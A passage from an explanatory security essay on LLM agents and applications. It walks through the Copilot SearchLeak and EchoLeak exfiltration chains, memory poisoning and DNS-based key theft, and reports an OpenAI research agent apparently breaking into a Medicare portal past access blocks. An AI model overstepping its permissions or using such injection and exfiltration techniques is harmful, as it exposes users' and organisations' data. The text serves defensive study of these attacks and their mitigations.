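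The deleted database is harder to classify because the agent's credentials allowed the deletion while its owner's instructions forbade it. It seems right to call the agent unreliable and its permissions insecure. Adversaries still matter for estimating risk, even if the definition does not require one. An accident that happens once in ten thousand tasks may be tolerable, but an attacker who knows how to cause it can make it happen every time.

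### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tests this definition, because it involved unauthorised access but no human attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to the AI Incident Database, it had reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

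OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the server's public interface, without an account or password. The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or had kept any access. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the direct effects minor.

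For Services Australia this was a security failure. The agent read files that the agency had not made public and wrote to a server without authorization. The agency's security staff handled the report like any other, confirming the flaw with the help of penetration testers and securing the system. A definition of security failure that required a human adversary would exclude this case, even though the staff would have done the same work if a person had broken in.

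One could keep the requirement by calling the agent itself the adversary. *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, comes close to this when it describes the model as acting of its own volition. Treating the agent as an adversary is useful for defenders, who should expect it to try the same techniques as a human intruder. But nothing in the published record suggests that the agent was seeking anything except data on medical spending.

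From OpenAI's side, the same event was a failure of safety and reliability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the missing property "agency control", which means that a model stays within its user's intent, its permissions and applicable policies. Asking what a perfectly obedient model would have done doesn't settle much here, because if nobody told the agent to respect access blocks on other people's servers, breaking in did not contradict its instructions. A human researcher would have known not to break in, but developers have to train or build that restraint into an agent.

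The portal had a conventional flaw, since a server shouldn't run instructions from strangers. But the case is not a mixed attack, because nobody manipulated the model.

The lack of an adversary matters most in criminal law. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI did. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one for a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. This would make the agent's lack of intent irrelevant.

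The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. That number is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because the company found the Medicare case in a review covering billions of runs, and some of the activity may have been trivial. Incidents can also take a long time to notice. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and told Services Australia on 10 September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two more that the company rated critical and that also took months to discover or disclose.

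### What backups, test systems and package checks can do

Ordinary precautions would have prevented or reduced much of this harm without any change to a model. Patching the portal would have kept out the OpenAI agent and any human who had found the same flaw. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* likewise warns its agencies that advanced AI makes known vulnerabilities, old systems and poor maintenance more dangerous. OpenAI could also have restricted the agent's network access to approved sites, or let it read web pages but not send arbitrary requests.

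Such precautions fail in ordinary ways too. OpenAI describes security tests that an outside company, Irregular, meant to run without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. When a GitLab engineer deleted the live database in 2017, the company found that its regular backups had not been working, and it recovered most of the data only because someone happened to have made a copy six hours earlier. An agent with permission to delete a database may also have permission to delete its backups. The backups should therefore be in an account that the agent can't access, and someone should practise restoring them.

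A single precaution often covers more than one failure. A list of approved packages stops invented names, misspelt names and many deliberate attacks. A separate test system limits the damage from a confused agent. It also limits the damage from a model with a hidden trigger, if the trigger shows up in testing before the model reaches live data. Backups help only when data is lost or corrupted. They don't help when a model reveals a memorised phone number or gives a jailbroken reply, because text can't be taken back once someone has read it.

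## Attacks that need both a manipulated model and a conventional flaw

A mixed attack needs both a manipulated model and a conventional flaw to succeed. In Snyk's attack on the Markdown server, for example, text on a web page manipulated the model, and a poorly secured tool then let it read any file. Some of the best-documented examples involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and calendars for its employees.

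### SearchLeak step by step

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's search page that the security company discovered and Microsoft has since fixed. When a victim clicked a link, the subject line of one of their emails was sent to the attacker's server. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that checks where links lead would not have flagged it.

A link to Copilot's search page can include a query, as with many search engines. As soon as the page opened, Copilot passed the query to a model that, unlike an ordinary search engine, follows instructions as well as looking for words. The attacker wrote a query instructing the model to find an email, copy its subject line, and include in its reply an image whose web address contained the copied words.

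Browsers fetch images automatically, and anything in an image's address goes out with the request. Microsoft's developers had anticipated this, so their software wrapped each finished reply in a code block, which makes a browser show an image tag as plain text instead of fetching the image. But the page displayed the reply as the model wrote it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the software added the code block. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

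Copilot's content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load images and other material, would still have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. But the list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose search for similar pictures downloads a picture from whatever address it receives. The attacker's image address therefore led to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's own server, that included the stolen subject line. The browser contacted Bing, Bing requested the second address, and the attacker read the subject line in the server's log.

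A stolen subject line can expose a login code, since many services put codes there. The same method could have reached meeting notes, shared files and anything else the victim was allowed to open. Microsoft's official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, rates it critical despite a score of 6.5, and reports no exploitation.

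### Removing one link at a time

Varonis argues that all three weaknesses were necessary, and removing them one at a time supports this.

If Copilot had treated the text in the link only as a search query, the attacker could not have put an image tag in the reply, and the other two weaknesses would have been useless. If the page had neutralised each piece of the reply before displaying it, the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the victim would have seen an odd line of text and the browser would have requested nothing. If Bing had not been on the list of allowed sites, the browser would have blocked the image.

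The display flaw and the forwarding flaw both have known fixes. Varonis advises developers to sanitise a model's output as it is displayed, not afterwards. In a streamed reply, a tag can arrive in two pieces that each look harmless, so the code must hold text back until there is enough to identify it. To prevent the forwarding flaw, Microsoft could have allowed only addresses that serve fixed images and excluded any service that fetches an address on request. Bing's image search worked as designed, and became a flaw in Copilot only because the policy let Copilot's page load images through it.

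No known fix stops injection completely, but a developer can prevent a link from submitting a prompt automatically by having the page put the text from the link in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. Web developers have long used similar precautions against cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user didn't intend.

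A better model might not have helped much, because Copilot's search page presented the attacker's words as the user's own request, with no reliable sign that somebody else had written them.

The attack needed a weakness at each of the three points, but other weaknesses could have worked. For example, another allowed service that fetched addresses on request could have replaced Bing. A year earlier, other researchers had used Microsoft Teams in the same way.

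### EchoLeak, a year earlier

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) by sending only an email to a Copilot user. They then waited for the user to ask Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material, retrieved the email along with internal documents, and put everything in one prompt. The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in an image URL.

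An attacker can't know what the victim will ask, so the email had to look relevant to many questions. The researchers wrote a long message with sections on common office subjects, such as leave of absence and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. Retrieval systems usually split long documents into passages and compare each passage with the question, so each section gave the email another chance of being retrieved. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot listed.

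Microsoft had several defences. A classifier checked for prompt injection, but the email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so it read like a colleague's request. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies. It detected the usual way of writing them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but missed a second way that puts the address on a separate line.

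The content security policy was the remaining obstacle. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that didn't require this step.

| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text reached the model | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In a link to Copilot's search page |
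| What the victim did | Asked an ordinary question | Clicked the link |
| Why the browser requested the image | The filter missed one way of writing it | The page displayed it before neutralising it |
| What forwarded the data | Microsoft Teams | Bing |

The last step of both attacks used an image address and an allowed Microsoft service. The list of allowed sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included every Bing address. Anyone who had then checked each site for services that fetch outside addresses might well have found the one that SearchLeak later used. Such a check is ordinary web security work and requires no knowledge of language models.

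Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

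The method was less new than the delay suggests. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim added a way to carry out such an attack without a click, in a product that many large companies use.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assess which defences would have stopped each step. They expect a stricter image policy to prevent the automatic leak, and they expect the same of a proxy that fetches only images whose addresses the application has signed. Marking outside text in the prompt might make the model less likely to obey it, but they do not expect this to stop the leak. These are judgements, because they worked from published descriptions and did not reproduce the attack. They are also inconsistent about keeping outside emails out of answers about internal matters. They describe this in the text as enough to defeat EchoLeak,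 but mark it in the summary table as failing against the automatic leak. The first assessment is more convincing, since an email that never enters the prompt can't influence the reply.

### Five routes from model output to harm

In both Copilot attacks, the model's output did harm because a browser rendered it. Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 flaws in their collection that needed a model and found five routes from output to a sink, including this one.

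| Route | Flaws | Example | Where a fix can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application runs code or expressions the model wrote | 20 | LangChain's LLMMathChain | Replace the function that runs the code |
| The application runs a database query the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex | Forbid dangerous operations in the database |
| The model chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server | Check the request inside the tool |
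| A page renders the model's output | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT | Sanitise the output at the point of display |
| The application parses the output and acts on it | 3 | vLLM | Read the values without evaluating them |

Most of these are probably mixed attacks, though a few, like the vLLM flaw, can also work when the model merely passes on a user's request. Four long-established types of injection weakness in the software that receives the model's output account for 65.9% of the 41.

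Rendered output makes up only a tenth of the total, but the collection leaves out hosted products like Copilot. Many of those display formatted replies in a browser, so the true share may be higher.

ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, shows why the location of a fix matters. Its developers had turned off sanitising in the component that displays messages, so a script in a model's reply could run in a reader's browser. An automated repair tool added code to neutralise HTML as the program prepared messages for display. But messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that stage, and a script inside one of them still ran. The developers fixed this by turning sanitising back on in the display component, which every message must pass through.

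Ma and colleagues often found this kind of mistake when they tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model. On average, the combinations correctly repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for other flaws in LLM systems. They did best on the three parsing flaws and next best on flaws where the application ran generated code, perhaps because there is often only one call to exec or eval to replace. One combination fixed 15 of the 20 generated-code flaws. Fifteen of the 20 combinations fixed none of the rendering flaws they tried, but each tried at most four, so a few more cases could easily change that result.

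Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of the failed repairs kept the software working but left at least one form of the attack open. Newer models would probably do better, but human programmers can make the same errors. Checking the operation that does the damage is safer than blocking whatever is distinctive about a malicious output, though blocking the output is tempting.

### Langroid's calculation field

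CVE-2025-46725 is a flaw in Langroid, a Python framework for building LLM applications. Langroid includes an agent, LanceDocChatAgent, that answers questions about a collection of documents. If the shop used it to find the average refund on kettles, the agent would need to retrieve the right records and then calculate the average. The model therefore produces a query plan, which can include a calculation to run on the retrieved records.

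The model writes the calculation as an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Langroid passed this expression to an evaluation function without checking it. An attacker who could influence the model, perhaps by chatting with a public assistant, could get it to write an expression that ran commands on the server. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) scores the flaw 8.1.

The attack works only if the model writes a hostile expression and Langroid evaluates it. Langroid's developers could do little to stop the model from writing one, so they worked on the evaluation step. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46725*, version 0.53.15 sanitises the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", and the documentation now warns about the risk. The same code change fixed a related flaw, CVE-2025-46724, in TableChatAgent, an agent that answers questions about tables.

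In February 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* described a way past the filter in Langroid's TableChatAgent. The filter was supposed to permit a list of table operations and raise an error for anything else, but one of its checks returned "false" for invalid input instead. The filter also failed to block some special attributes that Python attaches to every object, which can lead from a harmless table to the interpreter's own functions. An attacker could combine permitted operations to reach Python's eval function and run any code. Langroid's developers fixed this in version 0.59.32.

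LangChain's developers had also needed two attempts to fix LLMMathChain. In both cases the first fix still let the model's text reach a general-purpose evaluator. A programmer who filters the input to such an evaluator has to anticipate every way to run harmful code in a language as large as Python, because missing one is enough to allow an attack.

A safer design would let the model choose only an operation from a short list, such as sum, average or count, and a column to apply it to. Ordinary code would check both choices and do the arithmetic, so nothing would need to evaluate an expression. But the assistant could then answer only the questions its developers had planned for, and people choose a framework like Langroid largely because it can handle unplanned ones. A developer who wants to keep that flexibility can run the calculation in an isolated process with no network access or passwords,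 so that a hostile expression would give an attacker little to steal.

### When a conventional flaw gives control of the model

Attacks can also run in the opposite direction, from a conventional flaw to the model. An application has to store its instructions to the model, and anyone who can change the stored instructions controls the model without having to trick it.

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli, which staff use to search the firm's research and discuss their work. On 9 March 2026 the security startup CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an account of how its automated attack agent had broken into Lilli. According to the account, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where software can send it requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches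 in a database.

Each request to that endpoint contained named fields with values. Lilli's code used parameterised queries for the values but pasted the field names directly into the SQL command, so an attacker could put SQL in a field name. CodeWall's agent learned the structure of the command from the database's error messages and, after 15 attempts, began to receive live data. The known fix is to accept only field names on a fixed list.

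The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and the flaw let an attacker write as well as read. CodeWall reports finding 95 configurations, covering 12 types of model, that set how Lilli should answer, what it should refuse and how it should cite sources. A single database command could have changed those instructions for everybody at the firm. An attacker might have made Lilli distort financial advice, or put confidential details into text that consultants would later send to clients. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts, and there is no sign that anyone else did.

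McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention system prompts, so the claim that an attacker could have rewritten them rests on the account published by CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended that account before publication, which, if true, gave them a chance to object to the claim.

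D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact inputs, so outsiders cannot check every number in its account, such as the 46.5 million chat messages it says were exposed. D'Angelo still thinks the public record supports the general outline, in which ordinary web flaws gave access to a system that shaped the model's answers.

Developers can detect a changed prompt, so CodeWall's warning that such a change leaves no trace is too strong. A database can record every change to a table, and an application can compare its prompts with an approved copy each time it starts. Developers can also keep prompts with the program's code, or in a table that the public-facing part of the application can read but not change. Many companies reasonably keep prompts in an editable database so that staff can adjust them without releasing new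 software, but those prompts need the same protection as code.

Strictly speaking, this kind of attack is a conventional one with unusual consequences, not a mixed one, because it would do harm even if the model obeyed its instructions perfectly. A more obedient model would make the attack worse, since it would follow the attacker's rewritten instructions more reliably. Defenders can stop the attack completely by repairing the database code and the access controls. The flaw in Lunary that let one organisation edit another's prompts was of the same kind.

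An attacker can sometimes trigger a stored prompt without changing it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages. The extension offered nine built-in tasks and started one when the user clicked. It did not check whether the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. Browsers mark whether a click came from the user or a script, so a developer can reject fake clicks with a simple check. Training Claude to be more suspicious of web pages would not help, because the request appeared to come from the user.

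### Paths through the model

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that the model works as an intermediary as well as a target, with old web vulnerabilities spreading through it between the user's browser and the server. Earlier surveys of LLM security often treated the model as the final target of an attack. The Copilot attacks fit the newer description well.

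Each safeguard around Copilot made sense under its own assumptions, but those assumptions failed once the model could read an outsider's email, search internal files and write image addresses. Outsiders seemed to have no access to Copilot because only employees could put questions to it. A list of allowed image sites works well when a company's own developers choose the images on a page. Bing can safely fetch any public address that contains nothing secret. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, a classic setting for a confused deputy.

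This also changes how developers should rate small flaws. A page that displays text before sanitising it may be nearly harmless if only trusted colleagues write the text. If a model writes the text after reading a stranger's email, the stranger can exploit the flaw. A team that closed such a bug report as unexploitable may need to reopen it after adding an assistant.

Fixing a conventional flaw stops the attacks that depend on it, but attackers can still manipulate the model and look for another flaw to exploit alongside it. This has happened with Microsoft Copilot. Before SearchLeak, Varonis had found a similar one-click attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, but that instructions in a link still worked on the enterprise search page. In August, TechRadar's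 *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, another Varonis attack, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's saved memory.

The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, later found three more ways to steal data through Copilot with an email that the victim never opens. It disclosed them as ReLeak on 3 December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code in the third. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment for code, but the block failed. Microsoft patched one attack in September and the other two in November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026)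 quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

That verdict may be a little harsh. Researchers keep finding flaws in Copilot partly because it is a prominent target and they keep looking, and nobody has reported a real victim of any attack from EchoLeak to ReLeak. The patches also worked, since each new attack needed a different combination of flaws. Some conventional fixes stop more than one attack. If Microsoft removed all outside images from Copilot's replies, for example, no injected instruction could use them to send data out, however persuasive it was. Users would lose some useful pictures, and the saved files and the code would still need their own fixes.

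Even if Microsoft closed every such exit, a manipulated model could still do harm through its answer alone. Suppose an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot retrieves an email in which a fraudster has planted a false account number and an instruction to prefer it. The employee reads the answer and pays the fraudster. The browser has fetched nothing and no data has left the company, so there may be no faulty code to patch.

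## Treating the model as an untrusted component: what established security principles can and cannot do

Microsoft patched each attack on Copilot after researchers found it. A more general approach is to assume from the start that a model may output anything, and to build the rest of the application so that a bad output does little harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. The operating system runs the program without trying to determine whether it is trustworthy, and refuses any request to open a file it has no permission to read.

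### The parts that have to be reliable

When the model is treated as untrusted, security depends on a smaller set of parts, which engineers call the trusted computing base. For an agent, these are the operating system, the sandbox (an isolated environment in which the agent runs), a policy defining which actions and data flows are allowed, and a reference monitor, which is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against the policy before the action runs. If a hijacked model requests a forbidden payment and the monitor blocks it, the attacker hasn't breached the application's security.

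The same limits apply whether the bad request comes from a hostile email, a hidden trigger in the training data or a mistake. They don't make the model truthful or competent, and the position paper leaves those problems aside.

Four older principles determine what the trusted parts should do. In the shop's support assistant, they would work like this:

- Least privilege: the assistant needs to see the orders of the customer who wrote in, so its database login should reach those orders and no others. A hijacked model can still ask for the whole customer list, but the database will refuse.
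- Complete mediation: the £50 limit has to cover every route by which money can leave. A check inside the refund tool is useless if the assistant also has a general tool for sending requests to the payment company.
- Tamper resistance: the assistant must have no way to change the limit, its own permissions or the code that checks them. That code also has to withstand hostile requests, because a hijacked model may attack it.
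- Information-flow control: the application labels data by source or sensitivity and blocks its movement to places that the labels forbid. An internal staff note can't go into a customer's reply, and a stranger's text can't supply the account number for a refund.

A monitor that checks each request separately can miss a harmful combination of requests. For example, an office agent that is allowed to read a confidential report and to email a supplier can leak the report by doing one after the other. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a monitor that records what the agent has read during a session and can block the email on that basis. When agents pass work to other agents, Tallam would give each one only permissions that everyone earlier in the chain also has, so that delegating a task never adds authority. Tallam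 has tested the core of this design, but not yet with a live agent.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The position paper examines eleven published attacks and records which principles each product violated. It adds a fifth principle, that a design should allow for human error, such as approving a request without understanding it.

| Principle violated | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | 11 | Devin, a coding agent, sent secret keys to an attacker's server |
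| Least privilege | 6 | Devin could open any port on its machine to the internet, including one that exposed all its files |
| Complete mediation | 3 | A command-line tool passed a model's output to the terminal without removing control codes |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit the list of commands that needed no approval |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | An agent followed a web page's directions to paste a hidden command into a terminal |

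One of the eleven attacks planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which saves facts about a user and applies them in later conversations. When the macOS app read a malicious document or website, hidden text could make it save the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent everything the user typed to the attacker's server by putting it in the address of an invisible image and fetching that image. This last step resembles SearchLeak, but here a single injection affected every later conversation, even after the user closed the document.

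The app failed at tamper resistance because it let outside content write to its memory, which it treated as a record of the user's own preferences. It could also contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request called for it. Asking the user before saving a memory would have made the planted instructions easier to catch, and restricting image addresses would have stopped data from leaving through image requests. Restricting addresses is more dependable because it works even when the user clicks "yes" without reading.

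Another attack used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to leak secrets through a permitted network command. Claude Code asked for the developer's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. To contact a computer by name, the developer's machine first looks the name up in DNS, the internet's address directory, and that query reaches a server run by the name's owner. Instructions hidden in a code file told the model to read a file of secret keys and then ping a name that contained them. The attacker owned that name and could read the keys in the lookup request.

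This is a mixed attack. Its conventional flaw was exempting ping from approval, and removing the exemption fixes that flaw. A stronger fix is to let the agent's sandbox contact only approved addresses and to apply the same rule to name lookups, which removes the need to judge every command by what its arguments might carry.

The eleven cases are good illustrations but weak evidence of how often each principle fails. One security researcher, Johann Rehberger, published ten of them and also worked on *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper about the same cases. Most of the attacks demonstrate data theft, which violates information-flow control almost by definition. The classifications are also rough. According to the case descriptions, the memory attack also violates least privilege, but the summary table omits this.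 The two tables' rows for human error include a case in which an agent was tricked rather than a person. The researchers did not build and test the missing defences, and they say that a full defence in several of the cases depends on unsolved research problems.

### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools

David C reports a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads emails from strangers should therefore have no tool that the company wouldn't let a stranger use.

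The rule excludes the shop's original design. Customers can't pay themselves refunds, so an assistant that has just read a customer's email shouldn't be able to issue one on its own judgement. A member of staff could approve each refund. Alternatively, the shop could let any customer claim up to £50 back on a recent order, and have code check the order and the amount. With that policy, the assistant would have no power that the customer lacks, and a hidden instruction would gain the customer nothing. The rule is much harder to follow for a personal assistant, which is useful mainly because it can read strangers' emails and then act with its owner's authority.

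*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
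| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong item |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
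| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before reading outside data | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's words from the prompt once it has turned them into a query | Influence the query |

Suppose a company wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce design, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still trick the model into labeling a malicious file as an invoice, so that it is forwarded to accounts, but the attacker could do the same with an ordinary fake invoice.

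All six designs give up some flexibility, which matches the trade-off Kim and colleagues find across agents in general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees, and think it more productive to ask which narrower agents can.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is the best-known attempt to keep more of that flexibility. It combines the dual LLM design with code that a model writes in advance. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

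1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has a second model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches tags recording where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email. It has no tools, and its answer has to take the form of an email address.
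4. The interpreter gives that address the same tags as the email, because the address was derived from it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, such as forwarding the user's other messages, because the program is written before a model reads the email. But it can make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original 2023 dual LLM design had no defence against this. In CaMeL, the tags and the policy at the final step are meant to catch it.

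Fixing the structure of a task before untrusted data arrives is closer to a parameterised query than any of the training methods are. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal analysis of agents built this way. But a wrong value can do more harm in an agent's plan, where it may determine where a payment goes, than in a database query, where it usually returns the wrong record.

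### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. In later tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on another rival, also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half. Both papers may underestimate how many tasks CaMeL can complete, because researchers promoting their own system have little reason to tune a competitor's, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test.

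*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates the loss in completed tasks caused by CaMeL's policies from the loss caused by planning in advance. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Planning in advance already prevents many of the attacks. Of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, 97 require a tool or file that a sensible plan for that task would never include, and the policies matter for the other 47.

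Planning in advance failed in one unexpected case. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a step for every available tool and used the file's contents to select which steps to run, so whoever wrote the file could again control the agent's actions. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

Planning reduces task success less when the model is better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on a set of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A better planner can write programs that handle more situations, but strict policies still forbid the same movements of data, so the loss they cause may shrink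 more slowly as models improve.

How many tasks an agent can still complete under these defences also depends on how predictable the tasks are. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with less predictable tasks than AgentDojo's, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with every defence tested than with none. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an extreme case, because the planner has to write instructions for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

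### Tasks for which nobody has written a policy

A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions the app needs, because it does much the same thing every day. But a general-purpose agent gets a new task with each request, in ordinary language, so the permissions it needs change from one request to the next.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be able to open issue 745, write in its comment box and do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody will have written that policy before the user types the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change again, but by then the agent has read comments that outsiders may have written. Starting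 afresh would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that using a model to write or enforce the policy brings back the original problem, because an attacker can exploit even a low failure rate. However, the risk depends on what the policy-writing model reads. If it reads only the user's request, it may still make mistakes, but an outsider can't supply text to influence them.

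*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating ordinary language into formal rules and verifying that the two agree, but acknowledges that this check would be probabilistic. Words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning that software can test, and people might reasonably disagree about what they cover. CaMeL leaves people to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who finds permission systems hard to work out even after two decades in application security. Users who are asked to approve each doubtful action may soon approve all of them.

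Where a policy is enforced also matters. A rule about clicks is nearly meaningless, because a click at a certain point on a screen might log a user in or delete a file. A research system called ceLLMate instead checks the requests that a browser sends to websites, since those identify the operation. This works only if someone has described what each site's requests do.

Established security principles work well for narrow applications, which are all that many businesses need. The shop's support assistant has one job, so a developer can write the policy once, in code, and test it, which is harder to do for a general assistant.

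### Labels that spread, and labels that miss

Information-flow control is harder to apply to language models than to ordinary programs, where a developer can follow a value from one variable to the next. Any part of a model's output may depend on any part of the prompt, so the only safe assumption is that the output inherits every label in the prompt.

Suppose the shop's assistant drafts a reply from the customer's email, the returns policy and an internal staff note. The draft is now labeled both untrusted and internal, so the rules may forbid sending it to the customer even if it repeats nothing from the note. After a few such steps, nearly everything carries every label, and the labels no longer separate safe movements of data from dangerous ones.

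Using a separate model for each document keeps their labels separate, but no model can then compare the documents. Researchers have suggested estimating how much each input influenced an output, for instance by removing that input and seeing how the output changes. That would replace a firm rule with a measurement, which an attacker could try to distort.

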